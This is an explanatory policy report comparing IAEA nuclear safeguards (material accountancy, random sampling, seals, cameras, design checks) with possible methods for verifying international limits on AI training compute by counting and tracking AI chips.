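# Could IAEA Safeguards Tools and Nuclear Inspectors Be Used to Audit AI Compute?

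## How nuclear safeguards work and what an audit of AI compute would have to show

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called safeguards. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes them as technical measures for verifying that no state diverts material from peaceful activities to nuclear weapons, and says the IAEA applies them in 192 states.

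Researchers who work on possible international rules for artificial intelligence are interested in this system because such rules would raise a familiar problem: each government would promise to keep within a limit and want evidence that its rivals were doing the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) started from an IAEA framework to work out what inspectors of AI would need to establish. A framework is easy to borrow, but whether the IAEA's seals, cameras, laboratories and inspectors would be useful in a data centre depends on what each of them does in the nuclear case.

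### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards start with a declaration in which the state reports what nuclear material it holds and where. The state also reports later changes and provides design information for a new facility as soon as its authorities decide to build one. The rest of the system tests whether the reported figures are true, which the IAEA calls correctness, and whether the state has left anything out, which it calls completeness.

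Inspectors mostly check correctness. They compare a facility's operating and accounting records with the state's reports to the IAEA, and they check the material itself against both. This bookkeeping, called material accountancy, is the core of the system. Most visits are routine inspections, which may be scheduled, at short notice or unannounced, and during them inspectors may go only to the "strategic points" through which the IAEA expects nuclear material to flow. Ad hoc inspections cover a state's first report and international transfers. If the IAEA finds the state's information and explanations inadequate, it can call for a special inspection. Inspectors also compare a plant with its declared design throughout its life, because an operator who secretly altered it could run unreported material through it while all the declared material stayed in place.

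Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor stored material between visits. After counting the contents of a store, an inspector closes it with a seal that shows tampering or leaves a camera trained on it, then checks the seal or recording on the next visit. If it is in order, the earlier count still holds and inspectors don't have to repeat it. They call this continuity of knowledge. At some facilities, unattended sensors also send authenticated, encrypted data directly to the IAEA.

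Inspectors also take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and the IAEA's Clean Laboratory or certified laboratories in member states analyse them. A few particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level can reveal work that the operator kept out of its records.

Analysts at headquarters do most of the searching for what a state has not declared. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes their method. A team for each state lists the technical routes by which that state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take, from "near term" (two years or less) to "long term" (five years or more). For hidden plants, the team uses a model facility with standard times for processing a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot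 rule out that a bomb could be made. Short routes and routes that involve the most sensitive material get higher detection goals. The team then chooses the type and frequency of inspections, sampling and desk research needed to meet those goals. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used its current method to draw up or revise these safeguards plans for 45 states.

The IAEA uses all this to reach a yearly conclusion about each state. It does not punish violations itself. Baker and colleagues, who separate verification from enforcement, note that it passes apparent violations on to governments, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

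### What states have agreed to

IAEA inspectors' rights come from an agreement with each state, because membership of the IAEA does not oblige a state to accept safeguards. The IAEA (2021) distinguishes three types of agreement. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) make voluntary offers, in which each state lists facilities and the IAEA chooses among them. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have agreements that cover only specified items.

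Under the comprehensive agreement, the IAEA in practice looked only at the material that a state declared. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had built a hidden nuclear programme alongside its declared one. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model for an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. A state with a Protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, on related research, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain complementary access, the right to visit places beyond those they routinely inspect. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take samples outside declared locations when the IAEA thinks it necessary.

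Wider access allows a stronger conclusion. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state that also has a Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which implies that the state is hiding none. Reaching the broader conclusion is slow. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), almost three decades after the Board approved the model Protocol, the IAEA had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both documents in force. For some previously declared material in Iran, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025. An AI inspectorate would probably also be able to confirm the lists it was given fairly soon, but need much longer to conclude that nothing was missing from them.

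The treaty's exceptions also bear on AI. The United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, are both nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA inspects only the facilities they have chosen to offer. Under a serious AI treaty, they would have to accept much more than they have in the nuclear field. In the 1970s, the IAEA also introduced a lighter arrangement that suspended many ordinary procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. In 2005 its Board decided that the original text of this arrangement was a weakness in the safeguards system. The IAEA now draws no safeguards conclusion for states that still rely on that text. There were 13 such states in mid-2025. A treaty that excused countries with few AI chips would have a similar weakness, since a country with few chips this year can import many the next.

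### The scale of the work

The IAEA reported that in 2024 it had safeguards in force for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives figures for 2025, taken from a video the IAEA showed in November 2026. Inspectors carried out just under 3,000 field verifications across 191 states that year and checked more than 24,000 seals. The IAEA also operated almost 1,400 cameras, took close to 1,000 samples and obtained over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

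That comes to about eight seals for every field verification. Visits are also short. Nuclear Engineering International reports over 14,000 calendar days in the field for 2023, when there were more than 3,000 verification activities, so an average activity took about five days of one inspector's time. That level of staffing is enough only because so much of the evidence accumulates while no inspector is present.

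### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of large AI models. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres and connect them with fast cables so that many can work on one job. Training produces a model by processing a very large body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer users. A workload is any particular training or inference job, and the same chip can train a model one week and run one for customers the next.

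Engineers measure the work that chips do, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The compute of a training run follows from four quantities:

compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would need 180 days. Inspectors could therefore use a count of a state's chips to estimate the most it could train in a given time. They couldn't tell from the count what the state had actually trained, because the chips could have performed just as many operations answering users.

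Baker and colleagues build their scheme on this relation. They propose compute accounting, in which inspectors try to match all large-scale use of AI chips to permitted activities, so that none is left over for forbidden ones. Electricity and algorithms would be less suitable to track because they have many more uses outside AI. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, but add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, since the most advanced development was already near that size in early 2025.

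A high threshold keeps inspectors out of small computing centres and away from consumer hardware. It also suits the available methods, because inspectors who rely on random samples and approximate measurements have trouble telling a small violation from statistical noise. But inspectors could miss a finished model in use, because running it can take far fewer chips than training it did. Baker and colleagues concede that an advanced model might be dangerous even in small-scale use.

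### The questions an audit would ask

No treaty yet sets rules on AI compute for inspectors to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) discuss agreements that states are only considering, and judge that verifying rules on AI in data centres could become possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware inside data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by all sides, that could run checks without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of what is eventually possible, but stress that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

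An audit still needs a rule, and the simplest candidate is a treaty that limits or licenses large training runs. Under a limit, no run could exceed a set amount of compute, and inspectors would have to find out how much each run used. Under a licence, a developer could exceed the threshold if it met conditions such as passing tests for dangerous capabilities. Inspectors would then also need to know that the model they were shown came from the declared run. Whether either rule would make the world safer is a separate question, which Baker and colleagues also leave aside.

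With a rule of this sort in force, inspectors would have four things to find out about a state:

- How many AI chips does it have, and where are they?
- Have the chips stayed there since the last count?
- What did the chips compute?
- Does the state have other chips, at sites it has not declared?

Baker and colleagues divide the task slightly differently. For declared computing, their inspectors verify that models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they verify that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Their scheme does not list counting chips and keeping the count valid as separate goals, though nobody could account for the use of a known data centre without doing both. These tasks deserve separate treatment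 here because they are the closest to nuclear inspectors' daily work.

Good answers to three of the questions would not make up for a bad answer to the fourth. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre, an 80% chance of noticing that someone had removed chips, and a 20% chance of finding a secret site. A state that meant to cheat would build the secret site, and inspectors would have a 20% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues make this point about their own subgoals, but note that a state might also spread small violations across several of them and combine the gains.

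The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest when inspectors need to know what the chips computed. When a state diverts plutonium from a store, less remains, and a good enough measurement will show the shortfall. A chip used in a forbidden training run stays in its rack, and the run produces a file of weights that its owner can copy to another building or country. A state could therefore break the treaty with every chip present and every seal intact. The closest nuclear equivalent is a plant that also processes undeclared material, which is one reason inspectors check designs and take samples as well as keeping accounts.

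### Equipment, procedure and skill

Whether IAEA methods could be used on AI is a separate question for equipment, procedure and skill. Equipment carries over if the same object, such as a seal or a camera, would work in a data centre. Procedure carries over if the same routine would work with different objects. In that routine, the state makes a declaration, an inspector picks items at random, and someone compares the results with the records. Skill carries over if the people who now do the work could do it in the new setting with modest training. These differences affect cost and delay, because engineers can design a missing instrument once and manufacture it in quantity, whereas an inspectorate that lacks a skill has to hire or retrain people one at a time.

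Equipment, procedures and skills can differ widely in how well they transfer to AI compute, as the activities the IAEA lists for a complementary access visit show. Inspectors may examine records, look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. A radiation detector would tell them nothing useful about an AI chip, although they might still measure something with another instrument and compare it with the declared value. Examining records needs no instrument, and the procedure would hardly change. The skill is much less certain to transfer, because an inspector who can spot a false entry in a uranium ledger at a glance may see nothing odd in a false log of training jobs.

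## Counting chips by the methods used for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors establish how much material a state has by checking its records against what is physically there, and AI inspectors could begin the same way. Chips would be easier to count than much nuclear material. The harder tasks are deciding how many missing chips would matter and making sure the initial inventory is complete.

### Closing the books on nuclear material

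Operators of nuclear plants account for their material by material balance area, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as an area for which the operator can determine how much nuclear material enters, leaves and is inside. The operator records every movement in and out. About once a year, its staff take a physical inventory by counting and measuring all the nuclear material in the area, and the state sends the result to the IAEA as a physical inventory listing. The listing covers the material's type, quantity, location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), and any changes since the last report, according to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026).

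The IAEA calls the gap between the books and the inventory "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include plutonium that a reactor creates, and shipments include waste and other recorded losses. If an area starts the year with 500 kg, takes in 200 kg and sends out 180 kg, the books show 520 kg. If staff then find 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

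Whether 2 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, are separate items, and each is either there or not. The IAEA expects no discrepancy in an area that holds only items, and investigates any it finds, though the cause may only be a clerical mistake. Powders, liquids and gases are bulk material. Some of it stays behind in pipes and tanks, and every measurement has an error, so a discrepancy is normal at a plant that handles bulk material and can even be negative.

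Bulk accounting works worst at large reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) when such a plant closes its plutonium balance. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If inspectors set their alarm to go off in only 1% of years when nothing was stolen, they would have to disregard any apparent loss below about 186 kg. If the operator stole 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 1% to about 1.3%.

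Closing the balance more often helps somewhat. One month's throughput at this plant is about 670 kg, and 1% of that is about 7 kg. But an operator who took less than a kilogram each month would still be hard to catch, and repeating a measurement doesn't remove the error from a badly calibrated instrument. Inspectors at these plants therefore rely heavily on seals, cameras and design checks as well as the accounts.

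Chips don't have this problem, because they are items that can be counted rather than weighed. A data centre that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships 5,000 should have 115,000. If inspectors find 114,990, ten chips are missing. The right nuclear comparison is therefore a store of fuel assemblies, which are also counted as items.

### What carries over to a data centre

Most of the accounting procedure would carry over to chips. A building or a single hall could serve as the material balance area, and inspectors could check flows at the loading dock and the spare-parts store. IAEA rules also allow a state to request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors account for what enters and leaves that step. Krawec sketches a "Hardware Inventory Report" in which operators would list their chips along with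 the processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment around them, but rates its feasibility as low while no central authority can demand it.

A data centre operator could cheat in the same ways as a nuclear operator, except by hiding a theft within measurement error. A nuclear operator can replace stolen fuel with dummy assemblies, and a data centre operator could replace stolen chips with dead or fake ones. Inspectors guard against this by testing randomly chosen items.

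An operator could also borrow chips from another site during an inspection, so that inspectors counted them twice. The IAEA deals with borrowing by inspecting both facilities at about the same time, or by arriving at short notice on random dates. At fuel fabrication plants it combines random visits with "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator submits its operating data in near real time, before it knows whether an inspector will come. The same arrangement would suit a data centre, where technicians are always replacing faulty parts and an annual list would soon be out of date.

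A subtler way to hide diversion is to exaggerate losses. The IAEA warns that nuclear operators can overstate how much material they discard, so that their accounts still balance after a theft. If a data centre reported that 3% of its 100,000 chips had failed and been scrapped when only 1% had, 2,000 working chips could be taken without creating a discrepancy in the accounts. To detect this, inspectors would probably have to see the scrapped chips or watch their destruction.

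### How much matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans its work around the amount whose loss it must be able to detect and the time it has to detect it. This amount, called the significant quantity, allows for losses during processing, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

The time depends on how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into the metal parts of a weapon. When it estimates this conversion time, the IAEA assumes the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb. The timeliness goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary; the other figures are from 2022.

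| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
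| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may allow itself longer in a state for which it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

A timeliness goal determines how often inspectors plan to look, but they can miss it if a state refuses access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes such a case. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after military attacks on nuclear sites there in June 2025. In July it reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month, and that verification was overdue. By November it had gone five months without access to a stock that it estimated included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is more than ten significant quantities.

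The significant quantities are a convention, and critics dispute them. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. One kilogram of plutonium would then count as significant, and the uncertainty at the reprocessing plant would be eighty times the amount inspectors were trying to detect.

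### How many chips to check

An inspector with a list of 100,000 chips does not have to examine them all. Suppose a site lists N chips, of which d are dummies, and the inspector picks n at random. Each dummy escapes if it is not in the sample, which has a probability of 1 − n/N. All of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectorate is willing to accept a chance β of missing every dummy, it can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

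n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula for nuclear material and rounds the result up to a whole number. To find d, it divides the significant quantity by the average amount in each item, which gives the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty. The formula approximates an exact probability, as Krieger and Burr note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The difference between the two is negligible for large numbers of chips.

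The IAEA commonly works at three levels of confidence: 90%, 50% and 20%. For a site with 100,000 chips they give these sample sizes:

| Dummies among 100,000 chips | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | For 50% | For 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 70 | 23 |
| 100 | 2,277 | 691 | 223 |
| 10 | 20,568 | 6,697 | 2,207 |

An inspector would have a 90% chance of catching a theft of 1,000 chips with about 230 checks, and of catching a theft of 100 chips with about 2,280. At five minutes per check, 230 checks would take one inspector two and a half working days, and 2,280 would take about 24. The average nuclear verification takes about five days of one inspector's time, so the smaller job would be routine, but the larger would need a team.

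These figures assume that a check always exposes a dummy. If a check exposed a dummy only half the time, inspectors would need about 460 checks instead of 230. Inspectors can check spent nuclear fuel quickly because irradiated fuel glows blue under water, and they can tell it from a dummy with a viewing device held above the pool. Chips would need an electronic test, such as a short calculation that only a working chip of the declared model could finish in time. Engineers would have to design the equipment for such a test, and the inspectorate would have to trust it. An operator might also object to pausing a job on thousands of connected chips while an inspector tested a few.

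An operator might also remove only some of the chips from a server, or swap fast chips for slower ones in the same casing. To detect partial thefts of nuclear material, the IAEA checks most sampled items with a quick test and a few with a precise one. When items are packed inside containers, it samples in two stages, which would also work for chips in servers. The staff who draw up these sampling plans could do the same for chips with little retraining.

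### A significant quantity of chips

To use the formula, an inspectorate has to know how many missing chips would matter. Suppose a treaty forbade unlicensed training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a cheating state wanted to complete one in 90 days. Inspectors would calculate how many chips it needed by dividing the compute of the run by what one chip can perform in that time. With chips that perform 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, it would need 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds), or about 32,000 chips. If a country had five million chips and 32,000 of them were dummies, inspectors would need only 360 random checks across the whole country for a 90% chance of finding at least one. The checks would have to cover the whole country because a state with 50 data centres could take 640 chips from each.

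The figure of 32,000 chips is much less stable than the 8 kg figure for plutonium. It assumes a speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of the H100, which Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, announced in 2022. Nvidia's later B200 performs roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision, which cuts the number to about 14,300. The number also depends on how long a cheating state is willing to train. It would need only about 7,900 of the older chips to finish in a year, but about 96,000 to finish in a month.

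The last two figures show how quantity and timeliness depend on each other. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long the thief keeps it, but a stolen chip contributes only the computing it does before someone notices it is gone. More frequent inspections would therefore let inspectors tolerate the loss of more chips. The closest equivalent to a conversion time is the length of the training run, so a timeliness goal for a 90-day run would have to be well under 90 days.

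Better algorithms reduce the figure further, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the ability of models trained with a fixed amount of compute to keep rising quickly. If, for illustration, the compute needed to reach a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at first would take an eighth of that after three years.

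| Forbidden run | Speed of each chip (operations per second) | Time | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^15 | 90 days | 32,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^15 | 1 year | 7,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.25 × 10^15 | 90 days | 14,300 |
| Same ability after three halvings | 10^15 | 90 days | 4,000 |
| Same ability after three halvings | 2.25 × 10^15 | 90 days | 1,800 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^15 | 90 days | 320 |

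The last row uses the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than people. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Developers had already passed the higher figure. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,300 of the older chips could perform in 90 days.

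The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly five years to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the limit leaves a wide margin. Enforcing it by sampling would be demanding, because inspectors would have to check about 13,400 chips at a site with 100,000 to have a 90% chance of noticing that 16 were missing. It would be simpler to have every chip report its presence electronically, or to control the doors so well that nobody could carry a chip out.

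An inspectorate would have to revise its significant quantity for chips regularly, perhaps every year, whereas the IAEA's figures for nuclear material did not change between the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary. Each revision would probably be contentious, because a lower figure means more inspections and higher costs for operators.

### Registers that begin at the factory

Even a perfect count only confirms the list inspectors were given. If a state leaves 50,000 chips off its first declaration, its books will still balance every year. The IAEA has the same difficulty with a state's initial report on its nuclear material, which is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect.

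Inspectors could avoid relying on the state's word about new chips by starting at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a register where every data centre operator would list its chips and their locations and update the entry after a sale. Chip makers would register their plants, and every firm along the supply chain would document each transfer. Inspectors would visit the factories as well as the data centres to check that output matched the records. Scher and Thiergart judge that states could set up the ownership register in less than a year if they wanted to.

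The IAEA already does something similar, called transit matching. It compares the shipments that one area reports with the receipts that another reports, and twice a year sends states the results with requests for any missing information. The two figures for nuclear material can differ even when nothing is missing, because the sender and the receiver each measure the batch. Chips would be matched by serial number, so this kind of measurement difference would not arise.

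But a printed serial number is easy to copy. A stronger identifier is a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. An inspector's device sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the device checks the signature against the register. A dummy with a copied label would fail this check. Scher and Thiergart note that some chips, including the H100, already contain a private key. They doubt that the key is safe from a capable state, because anyone who extracted it could make another device pass for the registered chip.

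A register also needs a legal definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart take theirs from American export controls, which use total performance, performance relative to the chip's size, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. Unlike uranium-235, which is the same everywhere, a chip can be designed to fall just below a legal threshold. Negotiators would also have to revise the threshold as technology changed.

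The hardest chips to register are those that companies have already sold. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of AI-relevant chips in the millions. They knew of no central record of these chips, only public estimates that were often very uncertain. Accounting for this old stock would resemble bulk accounting, which is otherwise unnecessary for chips. If a country held an estimated five million chips, give or take 2%, the uncertainty would be 100,000 chips, about three times the significant quantity of 32,000. Inspectors would have to reduce that uncertainty with sales records, intelligence and tips from employees. The problem would shrink as old chips wore out and registered ones replaced them, although a state could keep unregistered chips running for years.

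Such a register is still a proposal. American export law defines which chips count, but Krawec gives hardware inventories in 2026 a low rating because no international body has the power to compel companies to submit them.

### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors could do some of the checking without a visit. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send messages to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. A cheat can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

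The check would reveal only a chip's general location, which operators might welcome. Inspectors could notice that a chip registered in Texas had turned up on another continent, but probably not that someone had driven it 50 km to a hidden hall. A state could also defeat the method by extracting the chip's private key and putting it in a cheap device at the declared site while the chip ran elsewhere. The chip must also have an internet connection, which some operators might refuse for security reasons.

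In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected such tracking to take two to four years to develop, putting it between late 2026 and late 2028. If existing chips proved too easy to tamper with, designers would need at least two years to produce better ones, and manufacturers would then need more than a year to replace most of the chips in use. A quicker route might be to enclose each existing chip with a small secure processor in a casing that would disable the chip if the casing were opened. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would still have to find the chips first, and rival governments would all have to trust that the processor had no backdoor.

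Manual counting needs none of this technology, so it is the more realistic starting point. But it requires states to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which Scher and Thiergart see as its main political difficulty.

### Whether chips can be controlled like fissile material

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object to the nuclear comparison. They argue that nuclear controls work because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and the states that supply these materials can refuse to sell them. AI has no equivalent ingredient, though chips come closest. Chip production is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

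In an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn consider this concentration temporary because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence that chips get past even tight controls. Developers can compensate for weaker hardware with better algorithms, and anyone can copy a finished model.

Supporters of chip tracking accept that chips are in some ways harder to track than nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Scher and Thiergart concede that a stolen AI chip would be hard to find, since from a distance it looks like any other computer equipment, but they argue that the factories are much easier to watch. Fewer than 20 plants make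 cutting-edge AI chips, and states could probably prevent secret production for some years by tracking those plants and the machines they depend on. Baker adds that inspecting chips in data centres might cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less, provided that ordinary consumer chips could not be used to get round the rules.

Both sides expect the concentration to weaken eventually. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to start a register soon, because doing so is far easier while there are few factories to watch. Horowitz and Kahn mainly criticise attempts to keep AI away from other countries, and their objection has less force against a treaty under which states count each other's chips. Such a treaty could work without denying chips to anyone, so long as a forbidden run needed many of them and no state could make them in secret. The smuggling is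 evidence that chips disappear when nobody counts them at their destination, which is an argument for a register as well as against relying on export controls.

Their point about algorithms is more damaging, because it would hold even if every chip were on the register. So would another difference they describe, which is that a first nuclear weapon changes a state's position at once, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually, at least short of some future breakthrough. Eight kilograms of plutonium is roughly enough for a bomb, but 32,000 chips is only a threshold that negotiators happened to choose, and a state with 31,000 would be almost as well placed as one with 33,000.

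## Keeping the count valid between visits: seals, cameras and remote monitoring

A count of chips is certain only on the day inspectors make it, because a technician can pull a server out of its rack in minutes. To keep the count valid between visits, an AI inspectorate would need something like the IAEA's seals, cameras and sensors. These tools, known together as containment and surveillance, record a theft but don't prevent it.

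### How seals record an opening

The oldest IAEA seal still in use is a copper and brass device from the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire through the lid or door, puts the ends into the base of the seal and snaps a copper cap over them. Before the seal leaves headquarters, staff scratch the inside and melt solder into it to make it identifiable, then photograph the inside, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and container for tampering, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the inside with the photograph. The IAEA therefore gets the result only after the trip, and a damaged seal doesn't show when someone opened it.

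The IAEA is gradually replacing this seal with one that an inspector can check on the spot with a handheld reader.

A fibre-optic seal uses a bundle of thin plastic fibres in place of the wire. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone into the loop comes out in a pattern that would be very hard to reproduce. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a new photograph on each visit. The seal can stay in place from one check to the next.

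An electronic seal sends pulses of light round a fibre loop and records the date and time whenever the loop opens or closes. Inspectors can read its log remotely and can reuse the seal, which suits places that staff have to enter regularly. By mid-2025 the IAEA had begun to replace its standard electronic seal with a newer one at eight facilities in four states, and had finished designing a wireless version.

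The IAEA can monitor a whole storage area with a laser curtain, which detects anything that crosses a set boundary, so inspectors don't have to seal every container separately. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024.

### Cameras and the route to Vienna

An IAEA camera sits in a building run by the people under observation, so analysts need a way to tell whether its pictures are genuine. The camera usually signs them digitally, using a secret key to compute a short code from each image and its time. If anyone edits a picture or substitutes an old one, the code no longer matches. A forger would need the key, so the IAEA keeps it in a protected core with the optical sensor and the critical electronics. The core detects tampering, and the camera's housing would also show signs of it. Batteries keep the camera running for long periods if the power fails.

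Inspectors set cameras to take pictures often enough that nobody could remove an item unseen. Moving a cask of spent fuel requires a crane and takes hours, but someone can remove a server in minutes, so cameras in a data centre would have to record almost continuously.

At many facilities, cameras, electronic seals and radiation sensors send their data directly to headquarters or a regional office. Elsewhere the equipment stores the data until an inspector collects it. Someone still has to review the pictures, although image-recognition software has begun to reduce that work. The IAEA had authorised such software at seven Canadian facilities by mid-2025.

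The IAEA's *Annual Report 2024* gives the size of this system at the end of that year:

| Equipment | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's own cameras | 1,359 | 231 facilities in 33 states |
| Cameras shared with state or regional authorities | 411 | – |
| Unattended monitoring systems | 180 | 64 facilities or regional offices in 26 states |
| Remote data transmission | – | 167 facilities in 32 states |
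| Seals checked during the year | about 25,800 | – |

The IAEA's cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors failed in fewer than one in 1,000 uses in the year to June 2025, largely because the agency installs spare units and replaces parts before they wear out. The agency credits these systems with preserving continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities.

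Nearly all of this equipment except the radiation sensors would work in a data centre, but inspectors would need permission to install it. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) explains that, under the IAEA's agreement with the European Union, the IAEA may apply seals only if the detailed arrangements provide for them. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably have to settle similar arrangements for each data centre.

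### Checking a building against its plans

Cameras on doors are only useful if inspectors know about every door. The IAEA checks a plant against its declared design in a process called design information verification. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, inspectors look for errors and omissions in the plans and for signs of misuse.

This is easiest during construction, before concrete and panelling hide the pipes and cables. The IAEA has been making such visits to a fuel plant in Japan and to Finland's underground repository for spent fuel.

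In a data centre, inspectors would compare the plans with the halls, loading docks, power lines, cooling and cables. A large undeclared hall would be hard to hide from someone who had followed construction. The 32,000 older H100 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 22 megawatts by themselves, at up to 700 watts each, and the hall would need transformers and cooling to match. An undeclared optical fibre would be much easier to hide, and it would matter more than an extra door because the owner could send a finished model through it.

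Many of the relevant data centres already exist, so inspectors would have missed their construction. Inspectors would also have to repeat the check whenever an operator refitted a hall for new chips. The procedure would carry over well, but it would need people who can read electrical and network drawings, and inspectors who know where pipes could be hidden in a fuel plant have only part of that skill.

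### Sealing racks that need repairs

Chips in storage are easier to keep track of between visits than chips in use. An inspector could count a crate of new or spare chips, test a sample and close the crate with the same type of seal that the IAEA uses on nuclear containers.

Fuel in a sealed cask is out of use, but a switched-off rack could start computing behind an intact door seal if its cables were still connected. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect the power and network cables and seal the sockets as well as the door.

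Working racks are even harder to seal because technicians keep opening them. Most power reactors stay closed for a year or more between refuellings, so nuclear inspectors can seal them. A data centre would be more like Canada's CANDU reactors, which are refuelled while running, often daily. The IAEA has to track the fuel going in and out of those reactors with cameras and automatic counters.

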